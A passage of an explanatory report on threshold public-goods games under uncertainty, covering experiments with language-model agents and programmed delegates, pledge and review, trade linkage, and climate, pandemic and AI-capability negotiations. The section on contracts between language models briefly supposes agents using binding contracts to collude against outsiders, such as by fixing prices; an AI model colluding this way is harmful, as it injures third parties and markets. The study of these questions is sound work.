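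Even those agents might give nothing when the range is narrow, because they will contribute only if they believe the others will too. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund largely grasped the structure of the equilibrium but held different beliefs, which weakened coordination. Scripted partners remove this difficulty. If the agent knows that nine partners will each give 15 chips, widening the range from 10 chips to 20 should halve a selfish agent's contribution, from 20 chips to 10.

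The experiment should also move the dividing line while keeping the range the same. With a range of 140 to 160, raising each player's loss from €15 to €25 moves the line from 15.8 to 26.3 chips, and the best reply to nine partners giving 15 chips each rises from ten chips to 20. Agents that only divide a number would give the same amount at either loss.

Another treatment could make low thresholds more likely than high ones. For example, the threshold could have a 90% chance of lying between 100 and 120 and a 10% chance of lying between 120 and 200, with equal odds within each part. The average threshold would then be 115, although the middle of the range would still be 150. Agents that split the average would give 11 or 12 chips each, and agents that aim for the middle would give 15. A version with unknown odds would show whether the strong preference for urns with known odds carries over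 to contributions.

Each treatment needs at least three sets of instructions: one with no goal, one that asks the agent to maximize its own earnings, and one that asks it to maximize the group's. The prompt should also state whether the partners are copies of the same model, other models or people. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether an agent cooperates because it expects its copies to do the same.

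Small changes in wording could outweigh the effect of the range of possible thresholds. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, in a one-shot game with a known threshold. Four players could each contribute up to 30 tokens towards a target of 60. In some versions, the prompt included a pre-filled contribution that the model could change.

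Models were more likely to choose a number when it was pre-filled, but the effect depended heavily on the sentence introducing the number. The same model could follow the suggestion under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Wording that emphasized the freedom to choose any number weakened the effect. An experiment on uncertainty should therefore have no pre-filled values and should not use 150 or 15 in examples. It could also borrow from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), which gives models the same threshold game in two logically equivalent versions, one about individual survival and the other about collective survival.

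Models may also fail because they get the arithmetic wrong. *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* found that agents in a climate-finance game often needed explicit numerical help to reason reliably. The experimenter could therefore give half of the groups a table of payoffs. Questions asked outside the game would show whether an agent knows how much one more chip reduces the risk. The published results may be in some models' training data, so the experimenter should change the story and multiply all the chip numbers by an unusual factor, adjusting the prices to match.

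A fair comparison with people would also require giving the agents the proposals, pledges and five practice rounds that the students had. It should cover the whole distribution of contributions, not just the average. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large prisoners' dilemma experiment with nine open-weight models in place of people. With the best match, a version of Llama 4, cooperation declined early and then stabilized, as it had among people.

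However, individual agents were much more alike than people. In a grid where everyone had the same number of neighbours, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Agents cooperated in 29% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that agents using a second model also varied less than people, and giving the agents different personas made little difference.

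Average contributions understate how much this uniformity matters in a threshold game. Ten copies of a model might all give 15 or all give nothing, so a small change in the prompt could move the whole group from an even chance of safety to certain catastrophe. Testing mixed groups would show how much of that risk comes from using copies.

The basic experiment would need only 9,000 calls per model, not counting the practice rounds. Five ranges and three sets of instructions, with 30 groups of ten agents for each combination, would require 450 games. In each game, every agent would make one call for its proposal and pledge and another for its contribution.

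## Experiments with delegates, contracts and penalties

Players in Magdeburg who faced a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips pledged twice as much as they gave, and they faced no penalty for breaking their word. Commitment might have closed that gap. A player can commit by handing the decision to a delegate, such as a program that nobody can change once the game begins. A group can commit by signing an agreement that penalizes members who give too little. Experimenters have tested both approaches, though rarely with an uncertain threshold.

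### Picking an agent from a list

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues had people in Brussels play the ten-round collective-risk game through simple programs. The game had the usual target of 120 units and a 90% risk.

In one treatment, each player picked one of five agents, labelled with letters instead of names. Three gave 0, 2 and 4 units respectively in every round. The "compensator" gave only if the other five players had together given 10 units or less in the previous round, and the "reciprocal" agent only if they had given 10 or more. All five stopped once the pool held 120 units. In another treatment, players set up their own agent by choosing its first contribution, a cut-off for the others' total, and what to give when that total was above, at or below the cut-off. In the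 last treatment, three people played with three agents taken from successful groups of agents that players had set up themselves.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Six agents picked from the list | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Six agents that players had set up themselves | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Delegation seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. The all-human groups come from the laboratory's earlier experiment on uncertain deadlines. Even with the two kinds of all-agent group combined, a gap as large as the one between 20 of 23 all-agent groups and 8 of 12 all-human groups would arise by chance about one time in five.

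Fewer players chose the agent that never gives, and more chose the one that always gives 4, than a model based on human play had predicted. Only 8% of the agents that players built themselves never gave, while 41% gave more when the others gave less. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, an earlier version of the paper by Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), reports that most players said they had wanted to raise the group's chance of success rather than their own earnings. People often do the opposite when they delegate to other people. In one experiment on sharing money that Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, people tended to choose representatives who gave away the least.

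An agent that is good for the group can be bad for its owner. Suppose four agents give 2 units per round, one gives 4 and one gives nothing, so that the pool reaches exactly 120 in the last round. The owner of the agent that gave nothing keeps all 40 units, while the owner of the most generous agent keeps none. Earnings varied more in groups with agents than in all-human groups.

Groups that mixed people and agents did no better than groups of people alone, although the agents came from groups that had succeeded. Most self-built agents reacted to what others gave, so an agent's success with one set of partners is a poor predictor of its success with another.

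People also underestimated the agents' contributions. In the failed mixed groups, 12 of the 15 human players thought the people had given more than the agents, but the agents had given very slightly more. In the successful groups, 16 of 33 thought so, although the agents had given about 8% more. Most players couldn't tell which members were agents, so their suspicion can't have come from watching how the agents played. An AI negotiator may therefore get blamed for a failure it didn't cause. Most people who had used an agent also said they would rather make their own decisions next time, though those who had set up their agent themselves were less reluctant to delegate again.

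### Turning an intention into a program

In a larger experiment, delegation made groups less successful. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied 115 online groups of four in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025). Each player had 40 units, the group target was 80, and groups that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. Some people played directly and others wrote a program to play for them. In both conditions, each player could give 0, 2 or 4 units per round in some groups, and any whole number from 0 to 4 in others.

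In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played directly reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 groups that used programs. The difference came from groups with five permitted amounts, among which 91% of the direct groups succeeded, compared with about half of the programmed ones. With three permitted amounts, the success rates did not differ significantly.

The programmed groups failed even though their members were willing to contribute. People who used programs contributed in more rounds than people who played directly. With three permitted amounts, their groups contributed an average of 92 units, well above the target. But some of these groups far overshot the target and others fell short, whereas groups that played directly ended close to 80.

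A program consisted of a first contribution, a table of responses to the others' average contribution in the previous round, and a pool size at which it switched to a different table. It could not use the round number. Suppose four programs each match the others' average, rounded to the nearest permitted amount (0, 2 or 4 units). If three start with 2 units and one starts with 0, all four give 2 units from the second round on, and the pool ends at 78.

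A group that was on schedule would have 72 units in the pool before the last round. A person who saw only 70 would know that the group needed 10 more and could add the missing 2. The owner could have set the program to give 4 units once the pool reached 70, but the program would then also give 4 when the pool held 72, wasting 2 units.

Narrowly missing the threshold is the worst outcome in this game. At a risk of 50%, players keep an average of 20 units if they all pay the fair share or all give nothing, but only 10 or 11 in the group whose contributions total 78. The people behind the four programs had intentions compatible with success, but the players had no way to correct a small error.

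After the first game, all groups played a surprise second game. Players with programs could see one another's settings and rewrite their own. People raised their contributions if their group had failed and lowered them if it had succeeded. With three permitted amounts, the average pool fell to 79.9 units, almost exactly the target. Even with the average on target, about half of the groups will miss it if their totals are widely spread.

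Groups that played directly and failed in the first game tended to give less in the second. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate feel less betrayed, perhaps because they see a low contribution as a programming mistake. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only seven groups that played directly and failed.

The two experiments differed in group size, risk and setting, so they can't show why delegation seemed to help in one and hurt in the other. But the 2025 result does challenge the theoretical model in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024). In that model, groups succeed more often when people choose an imperfect strategy and an agent carries it out perfectly than when people play themselves and make mistakes. In the 2025 experiment, people who played directly could correct their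 mistakes in later rounds, so those mistakes may have mattered less than the model implies.

### Why a delegate can work as a commitment

An owner who can't change the program can't act on the temptation to stop giving when the others seem likely to reach the target anyway, or to retaliate in anger when someone gives too little. The owner also has to think through the whole game in advance instead of reacting round by round.

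Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a program. The results were the same when participants only stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so planning ahead may matter more than using a machine. If so, a language-model agent that makes a fresh decision in every round, as Huynh and colleagues' agents did, would not provide the same commitment unless its principal fixed its instructions and the agent reliably followed them.

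A commitment can reassure other players only if they know about it. In the Brussels experiment, players chose their agents without seeing anyone else's, so each agent bound its owner but gave the other players no reason to contribute. Domingos and colleagues suggest letting players announce which agents they chose, as players in other experiments announce pledges.

Even a public commitment may not secure cooperation when the threshold is uncertain. In the one-shot game where the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, suppose nine players publicly bind themselves to give all 20 of their chips. This makes free riding safer for the tenth player, who still earns €8 more on average by keeping the expensive chips than by giving them.

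Conditional commitments can turn this prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game. Each player could submit a program that gives 20 chips if all the other programs contain the same rule, and otherwise gives nothing. If all ten do so, everyone earns €30, including the separate €20. A player who submits any other program makes the rest give nothing and can then earn at most €16, so nobody gains by deviating. This works only if every player can read the programs and nobody can secretly replace them. A single faulty program would also make all the others give nothing.

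### Programs that can't take in new information

Commitment has a drawback when scientists may learn more about the threshold. In the 2026 early-warning experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, some groups of five started with a threshold range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold lay between 145 and 155. Suppose the players had instead used programs that give 2 tokens every round, a sensible way to aim for the middle of the original range. Each player would have given 10 tokens by the time the warning arrived. The table shows what each could then expect to keep.

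| What all five players do after the warning | Group total | Chance of avoiding the loss | Tokens kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the program | 100 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Stop giving | 50 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Give the maximum of 4 in every round | 150 | 50% | 5.5 |

The fixed program does worst because it keeps contributing towards a target that no longer offers protection. The programs in the two delegation experiments would have had the same problem, since they responded only to contributions.

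Letting owners rewrite their programs after a warning would solve this problem but would also let them free ride again. A possible compromise is to commit to a rule instead of an amount. For example, each of ten players could bind a delegate to pay a tenth of the highest threshold that a named scientific panel considers possible. The payment would then change with the forecast, but owners could not change it at will. The players would have to choose the panel before they knew what it would report, and a late warning could still raise the required payment above what they had left.

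Unlike a table of responses, a delegate built on a language model could read a scientific report that its principal had not foreseen. But the more freedom the delegate has to interpret new information, the less the other players can rely on what it will do. No experiment appears to have measured this trade-off.

### Grading one another's pledges

Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country chooses its own contribution, which others then review. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such a review raises contributions when the threshold is uncertain.

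The 195 students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Each had five chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1.00, and every chip put in the pot returned €0.05 to each player. The threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 chips, and if the group fell short, each player lost €20. According to the formula for the dividing line, self-interest supports contributing enough to rule out catastrophe only if the range is no wider than about 21 chips. The range here was 50, so the players faced a prisoners' dilemma.

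Players proposed a group target, made pledges, and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), before contributing, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

A review raised players' pledges in all three treatments. It also raised their proposed targets by about 13 chips when it came before or after the contributions. Contributions barely changed when the review came before the end. When it came at the end, they were 19% higher than without a review, but this difference could be due to chance. The average risk of catastrophe was 84% without a review and 62% with one at the end.

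Players received their final grades after the last contribution, so the final review could only have affected contributions if players expected to be graded. In that review, players who had contributed more got better grades, but those who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contribution. Players also graded themselves leniently, giving their own conduct an average of 2.4, compared with 3.6 from others (lower is better).

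Across all treatments, 11 of the 39 groups had at least an even chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Only one of those 11 included a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that were certain to fail had an average of 1.7 such players. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should keep the review but add agreements that change the incentive to free ride.

### Trade restrictions and technology standards

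The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is their main example of such an agreement. It bans trade in CFCs, the ozone-depleting chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, between countries that have joined and countries that have not. A country that joins when few others belong loses most of its partners for this trade, as does a country that stays out when most others have joined. Once membership passes a tipping point between these two extremes, every remaining country does better by joining.

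Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain that the treaty required a minimum number of members before it took effect, which avoided the risk of being stuck below this point. They cite a statistical study by Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

Technology standards can work the same way. MARPOL, an international agreement on oil pollution at sea, required tankers to meet a new technical standard. Coastal states had their own reasons to keep ships that didn't comply out of their ports. As more ports turned these ships away, shipowners could earn less from old tankers, so adopting the standard became worthwhile even for owners who didn't care about pollution.

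Both agreements replace an uncertain natural threshold with a knowable one. A country can count how many of its trading partners have signed, even though it cannot calculate exactly how much its own restraint reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

Trade penalties are not always strong enough. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, *N* identical countries each choose whether to contribute to a public good. A country that doesn't contribute saves α − β, and free trade with one partner is worth *b* − *c* more than a trade war. If countries outside the agreement retaliate against tariffs, linking trade to the public good helps only if

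(*b* − *c*) × (*N* − 1) > α − β

so that losing free trade with everyone else costs more than free riding saves. Otherwise, the linked game is still a prisoners' dilemma. If the condition holds, it is a coordination game, and the group can still fail, with damage to trade as well. The economist William Nordhaus reached more optimistic results for a "climate club" that imposes tariffs on outsiders, but assumed that the outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg consider a promise not to retaliate hard to believe.

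The experiment compared separate and linked issues in groups of five students. With high gains from trade, a player who free rode while the other four contributed earned 25 tokens instead of 22 if the issues were separate, but only 13 if they were linked. With low gains, the free rider earned 17 tokens instead of 14 if the issues were separate, and 13 if they were linked. When the issues were linked, a player earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did so in the high-gains version, or if all four did in the low-gains version.

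Groups voted four times on whether to link the issues and played five rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, one vote in favour was enough to link them, and no one had to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes when gains were high or four when they were low, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. The table shows the results after the first and last votes, with 20 groups in each row.

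| | Linked, first vote | Contributions in linked groups | Linked, last vote | Contributions in linked groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gains, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High gains, multilateral | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low gains, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low gains, multilateral | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that kept the issues separate after the last vote had contributions between 17% and 36%. Linking therefore worked, but it was risky under the unilateral rule because groups that linked and then failed to coordinate rarely recovered. Groups under the multilateral rule started more slowly, but those that first voted against linking often changed their minds later.

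A further treatment required a majority vote but let those who had voted for linking break their promise. It did no better than the unilateral rule. In the published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires a majority that both agrees and commits. The two majority treatments differed only in whether supporters could back out, so comparing them gives some of the clearest evidence on what commitment adds.

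The game has no catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether penalties would work as well when players disagree about how much effort is needed. The experiment also enforced the commitment automatically. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries usually comply with treaties they have joined and that getting them to join is harder. But a country can still withdraw from a treaty, and in 2017 the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement.

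### Mediators and contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of commitment using language models instructed to maximize their own points. The models played four games: the prisoners' dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

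The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game. Repetition gave the same players an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Reputation had players change partners but showed them a record of what their new partner had done. Mediation let a player hand the decision to a mediator whose rules were public. Contracts let players agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

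The study's prisoners' dilemma shows how mediators and contracts work. Two cooperators earn 2 points each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. A mediator can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player also delegates. A contract can require every defector to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of nothing, so cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

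In the next table, a score of 0 means the models earned as much as they would have if everyone had defected, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as they would have if everyone had cooperated. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
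| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always made the selfish choice, and selection made that worse. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection drove out the models that cooperated badly. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, selfish strategies spread in large groups without such a mechanism.

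In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand because they make the new incentives explicit, whereas a model has to interpret a reputation. Showing more of the record lowered the score. Tewolde also warns that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might do better.

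A high average can hide large differences between principals. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation alone, which is possible because contracts transfer points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes too nice under contracts. A company represented by a weaker negotiator might therefore sign an agreement that helps the group but leaves the company with a poor result.

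These games had two or three players, known payoffs and perfect enforcement. Negotiators from rival states have no neutral program that can take money from one and give it to another. Agents that can make binding contracts could also use them to collude against outsiders, for example by fixing prices.

### Which remedies have faced an uncertain threshold

Only one of these remedies, pledge and review, has been tested with an uncertain catastrophe threshold, and it had a small effect on contributions. No published experiment appears to have tested programmed delegates, trade penalties, technology standards, mediators or contracts under the same conditions, but the payoffs in the one-shot game with poker chips show what some of them would have to achieve.

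If a group is on course for complete safety, a penalty must at least match a player's average gain from withholding an expensive chip to remove the temptation to do so. That gain is €0.20 when the threshold lies between 140 and 160 chips, and €0.80 when it lies between 100 and 200. It can't exceed €0.95 however wide the range, because the chip costs €1.00 and always returns €0.05 to its giver. A penalty of €1.00 for each missing chip would therefore be enough, even if no one knew where the threshold was or how uncertain it was. The players would still have to agree on how many chips each should give, and someone would have to impose the penalty, possibly at a cost.

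Mediators and contracts should also work in principle. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues covers any game with a finite number of choices in which some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the game. When the threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, each player earns €14 more if everyone gives 20 chips than if everyone gives nothing, so the proof applies if players care about average earnings. But everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium, and the models in *CoopEval* fell well short of what the theory allows even in much simpler games.

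A new technology could help by lowering the cost of contributing. With a range of 100 to 200 chips, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to the player who contributes it. If a shared standard cut the chip's price from €1.00 to below €0.20, each player would gain by buying it once the group's total was within the range, and no one would need to impose a penalty. A smaller cut might also help, as the lower price may have done in Vienna.

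## Climate, pandemic and AI negotiations

In laboratory threshold games, an experimenter decides where the threshold can lie, counts every contribution and takes money from groups that fall short. Nobody does all of this in negotiations over climate, pandemics or AI. Climate talks are the most similar to the games, because emissions add up to a total that scientists can estimate and the climate probably has tipping points. Pandemic talks are less similar because they are mainly about an exchange between countries, and AI negotiations are less similar because developers disagree about what to measure.

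### Climate targets and tipping points

Under the Paris Agreement, countries aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Both limits are political choices about how much risk to accept. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces text from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), describes the danger as rising gradually. Every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C, and every year spent above that level, raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral reefs.

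UNEP has also changed what it counts as a path to 1.5°C, which nobody could do with a natural threshold. Its 2025 report used a scenario in which emission cuts began in 2020. Against that scenario, countries' current pledges for 2035, including those that depend on conditions such as outside finance, would fall short by 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In the 2026 report's scenario, cuts start in 2025, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, and temperatures have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Against this scenario, the same pledges would fall short by 16 billion tonnes, so the change of scenario alone reduces the gap by nine billion tonnes.

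A target of this kind gives countries something to coordinate on, but not the incentive that a known catastrophe threshold does. Students who knew the threshold paid because falling one chip short would have cost each of them €15. If a country adds another hundredth of a degree of warming beyond 1.5°C, the damage gets only slightly worse.

The theory applies to physical and social tipping points, both of which are only roughly estimated. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* treats about 4°C of warming as the level at which societal collapse across the globe becomes a serious concern. Warming above 3°C would threaten the habitability of tropical regions and food production in temperate ones, and warming above 2°C could make coral atolls such as Kiribati uninhabitable. The paper attaches no probabilities to these outcomes. Negotiators therefore face several possible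 catastrophes of different sizes, in conditions closer to ambiguity than to a gamble with known odds.

Even if scientists knew the exact temperature of a tipping point, countries wouldn't know exactly how much to cut, because the same emissions could cause more or less warming. The paper reproduces projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. In its intermediate emissions scenario, the best estimate of warming for 2081–2100 is 2.7°C, with a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C. UNEP estimates, as reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, that five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming. At that rate, the 1.4°C range equals the warming from about 70 years of current emissions.

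The same estimate shows roughly how little one country can change. Suppose, for illustration, that a tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere between 2°C and 4°C, and that the world is heading for a temperature within that range. The table shows the effect of a country, or a group acting as one, stopping all its emissions for five years. The last column shows how large its own loss from the catastrophe would have to be to justify stopping.

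| Share of world emissions | Warming avoided | Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Loss that would justify the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001°C | 0.05 percentage points | 2,000 times the cost |
| 30% | 0.03°C | 1.5 percentage points | 67 times the cost |
| 100% | 0.1°C | 5 percentage points | 20 times the cost |

These figures leave out the ordinary benefits of less warming, which make cuts more worthwhile in every row. They also assume that other countries don't respond. Still, a few large emitters acting together are much closer than a small country to the point where cuts serve their own interests.

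Countries can measure their joint effort well across a decade but poorly from one year to the next. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024, but the estimates are too uncertain for UNEP to say whether emissions rose or fell. The longer trend is clearer, as emissions grew by an average of 1.7% per year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% per year since 2016. After each round of the ten-round game, by contrast, players saw exactly what everyone had given.

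### What countries have pledged

About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. The table compares these pledges with the cuts on UNEP's new path to 1.5°C, all relative to 2025 emissions.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts on the path to 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |
| Cuts if countries carry out their pledges in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

For a path that keeps warming below 2°C, the gap in 2035 is smaller, at six billion tonnes.

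Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Countries' commitments would lead to 2.6°C, as Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports. Keeping every commitment would close only 0.2°C of the 0.8°C gap between current policies and the 2°C limit, and the other 0.6°C would remain because the commitments themselves are too weak.

By contrast, the Magdeburg students who faced the widest range of possible thresholds lost more protection by breaking their promises than by promising too little. One possible reason for the difference is that governments have to defend missed pledges at home and at later summits, so they promise what they expect to do anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg's view that countries usually comply with the treaties they join is consistent with this.

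The climate shortfall is weak evidence that threshold uncertainty reduces cooperation, because ordinary free riding could also produce it. Students who faced gradual damage but no possible catastrophe gave about half of what was best for the group. Countries also disagree about who should pay, a problem the laboratory groups avoided because their members were identical. Observation alone can't separate these causes, because we can't see how the same countries would act if everyone knew the tipping point.

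Some mitigation may not be a sacrifice. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that policies promoting solar and wind power in one place lower their price everywhere, until clean power costs less than fossil fuels. It also argues that phasing out fossil fuels would noticeably reduce warming within two decades, so people alive today would benefit. UNEP reports that solar and wind have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. In terms of the game, the price of a chip is falling below what the chip returns to its buyer. Where that has happened, countries have reason to cut emissions whatever they believe about tipping points, but the falling price does not help with cuts that remain expensive.

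### Pandemics and the containment threshold

A disease outbreak has a real threshold. If each infected person would pass the disease to *R* others without precautions, the outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. With an *R* of 3, that is two thirds. If a country prevents only 60%, each case leads to 1.2 new ones, and 100 cases become about 620 after ten rounds of infection. If it prevents 70%, each case leads to 0.9 new ones, and 100 cases become about 35 after ten rounds.

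At the start of an outbreak, nobody knows *R*. If it could be anything from 2 to 4, the effort needed lies between 50% and 75%. But health authorities soon see whether cases are rising or falling and can adjust, whereas the students in the one-shot game learned the threshold only after they had contributed. The larger problem may be that extra effort in some countries can't always make up for failure in another, because a country that lets an outbreak grow can reinfect others that had contained it.

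Antibiotic resistance fits the idea of a single threshold less well, although Barrett and Dannenberg count it as an example. Resistance can spread gradually, and doctors can switch to another drug as long as one still works. Antibiotics may therefore lose their effectiveness in steps, with each step serving as a warning of the next.

For a future pandemic as a whole, no level of preparation guarantees safety, and nobody can state the range in which a safe level might lie. The negotiators have not tried to define one. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but countries have not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. They now aim to complete it for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic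 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for quick and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. After two weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador said that negotiators had made considerable progress on both parts of this exchange (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026).

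The negotiators do have to set one boundary, the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the draft definition they discussed in September, which covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Open questions included how to assess the risk, whether to add a list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza viruses.

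A vague definition would let a country avoid sharing samples by arguing that its own pathogen doesn't qualify. A closed list would be easier to check but would miss new diseases. A vague definition resembles an uncertain threshold in that countries may not know when their duty begins, but negotiators can reduce this uncertainty by writing a better definition.

Negotiators also differ over how much time to take. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan's organisation, the advocacy group Third World Network, that the stakes were too high to rush. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects is concerned about moving too slowly.

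The collective-risk game is a poor model of this exchange. Samples, sequences and vaccine doses are easy to count, but a country that shares a sample today has to trust that others will share vaccines later. *CoopEval* includes a closer model, a game in which one player invests and the other can share the returns. The second player might keep everything, and knowing a threshold exactly wouldn't reduce that risk.

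### Did living through a pandemic change cooperation?

Recently experiencing a catastrophe might make people cooperate more, even in unrelated situations. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*. They had run an experiment in Spain in 2018 with 286 participants, and repeated it in June 2020 with 293 new ones.

On each of 28 days, participants joined a new group of six, received 100 points each and chose how many to give. A group that collected 300 points was safe. Otherwise, its members had a 90% chance of losing everything in one half of the experiment and a 60% chance in the other. Contributions and success rates remained similar after Covid-19 arrived, contrary to the researchers' predictions. Beliefs about how much one ought to give also stayed about the same, but these norms became slightly stronger,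 meaning that the beliefs agreed more closely with one another and with what others did.

In the 2018 experiment, people also immediately gave more when the risk rose from 60% to 90%, but reduced their contributions more slowly when it fell from 90% to 60%. If countries behave the same way, cooperative habits formed in a dangerous period could outlast it for a while, which is an argument for concluding agreements soon after a pandemic. But this is a long way to extrapolate from a game about points. The game also had a known threshold, and a comparison of 2018 with 2020 can't rule out that something other than Covid-19 pushed cooperation the other way.

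### AI and the dispute over perplexity

Nobody has established the level of capability at which AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, or agreed on a scale for measuring it. Players in the laboratory experiments who didn't know the threshold still knew that it was a number of chips.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower values. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed perplexity until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

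On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their proposal has two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

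Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's figures. But perplexity describes a model only after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stage, reinforcement learning, when the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes two of Anthropic's objections. A limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own problems in making models behave as intended, and developers could use the waiting time to discover better training methods.

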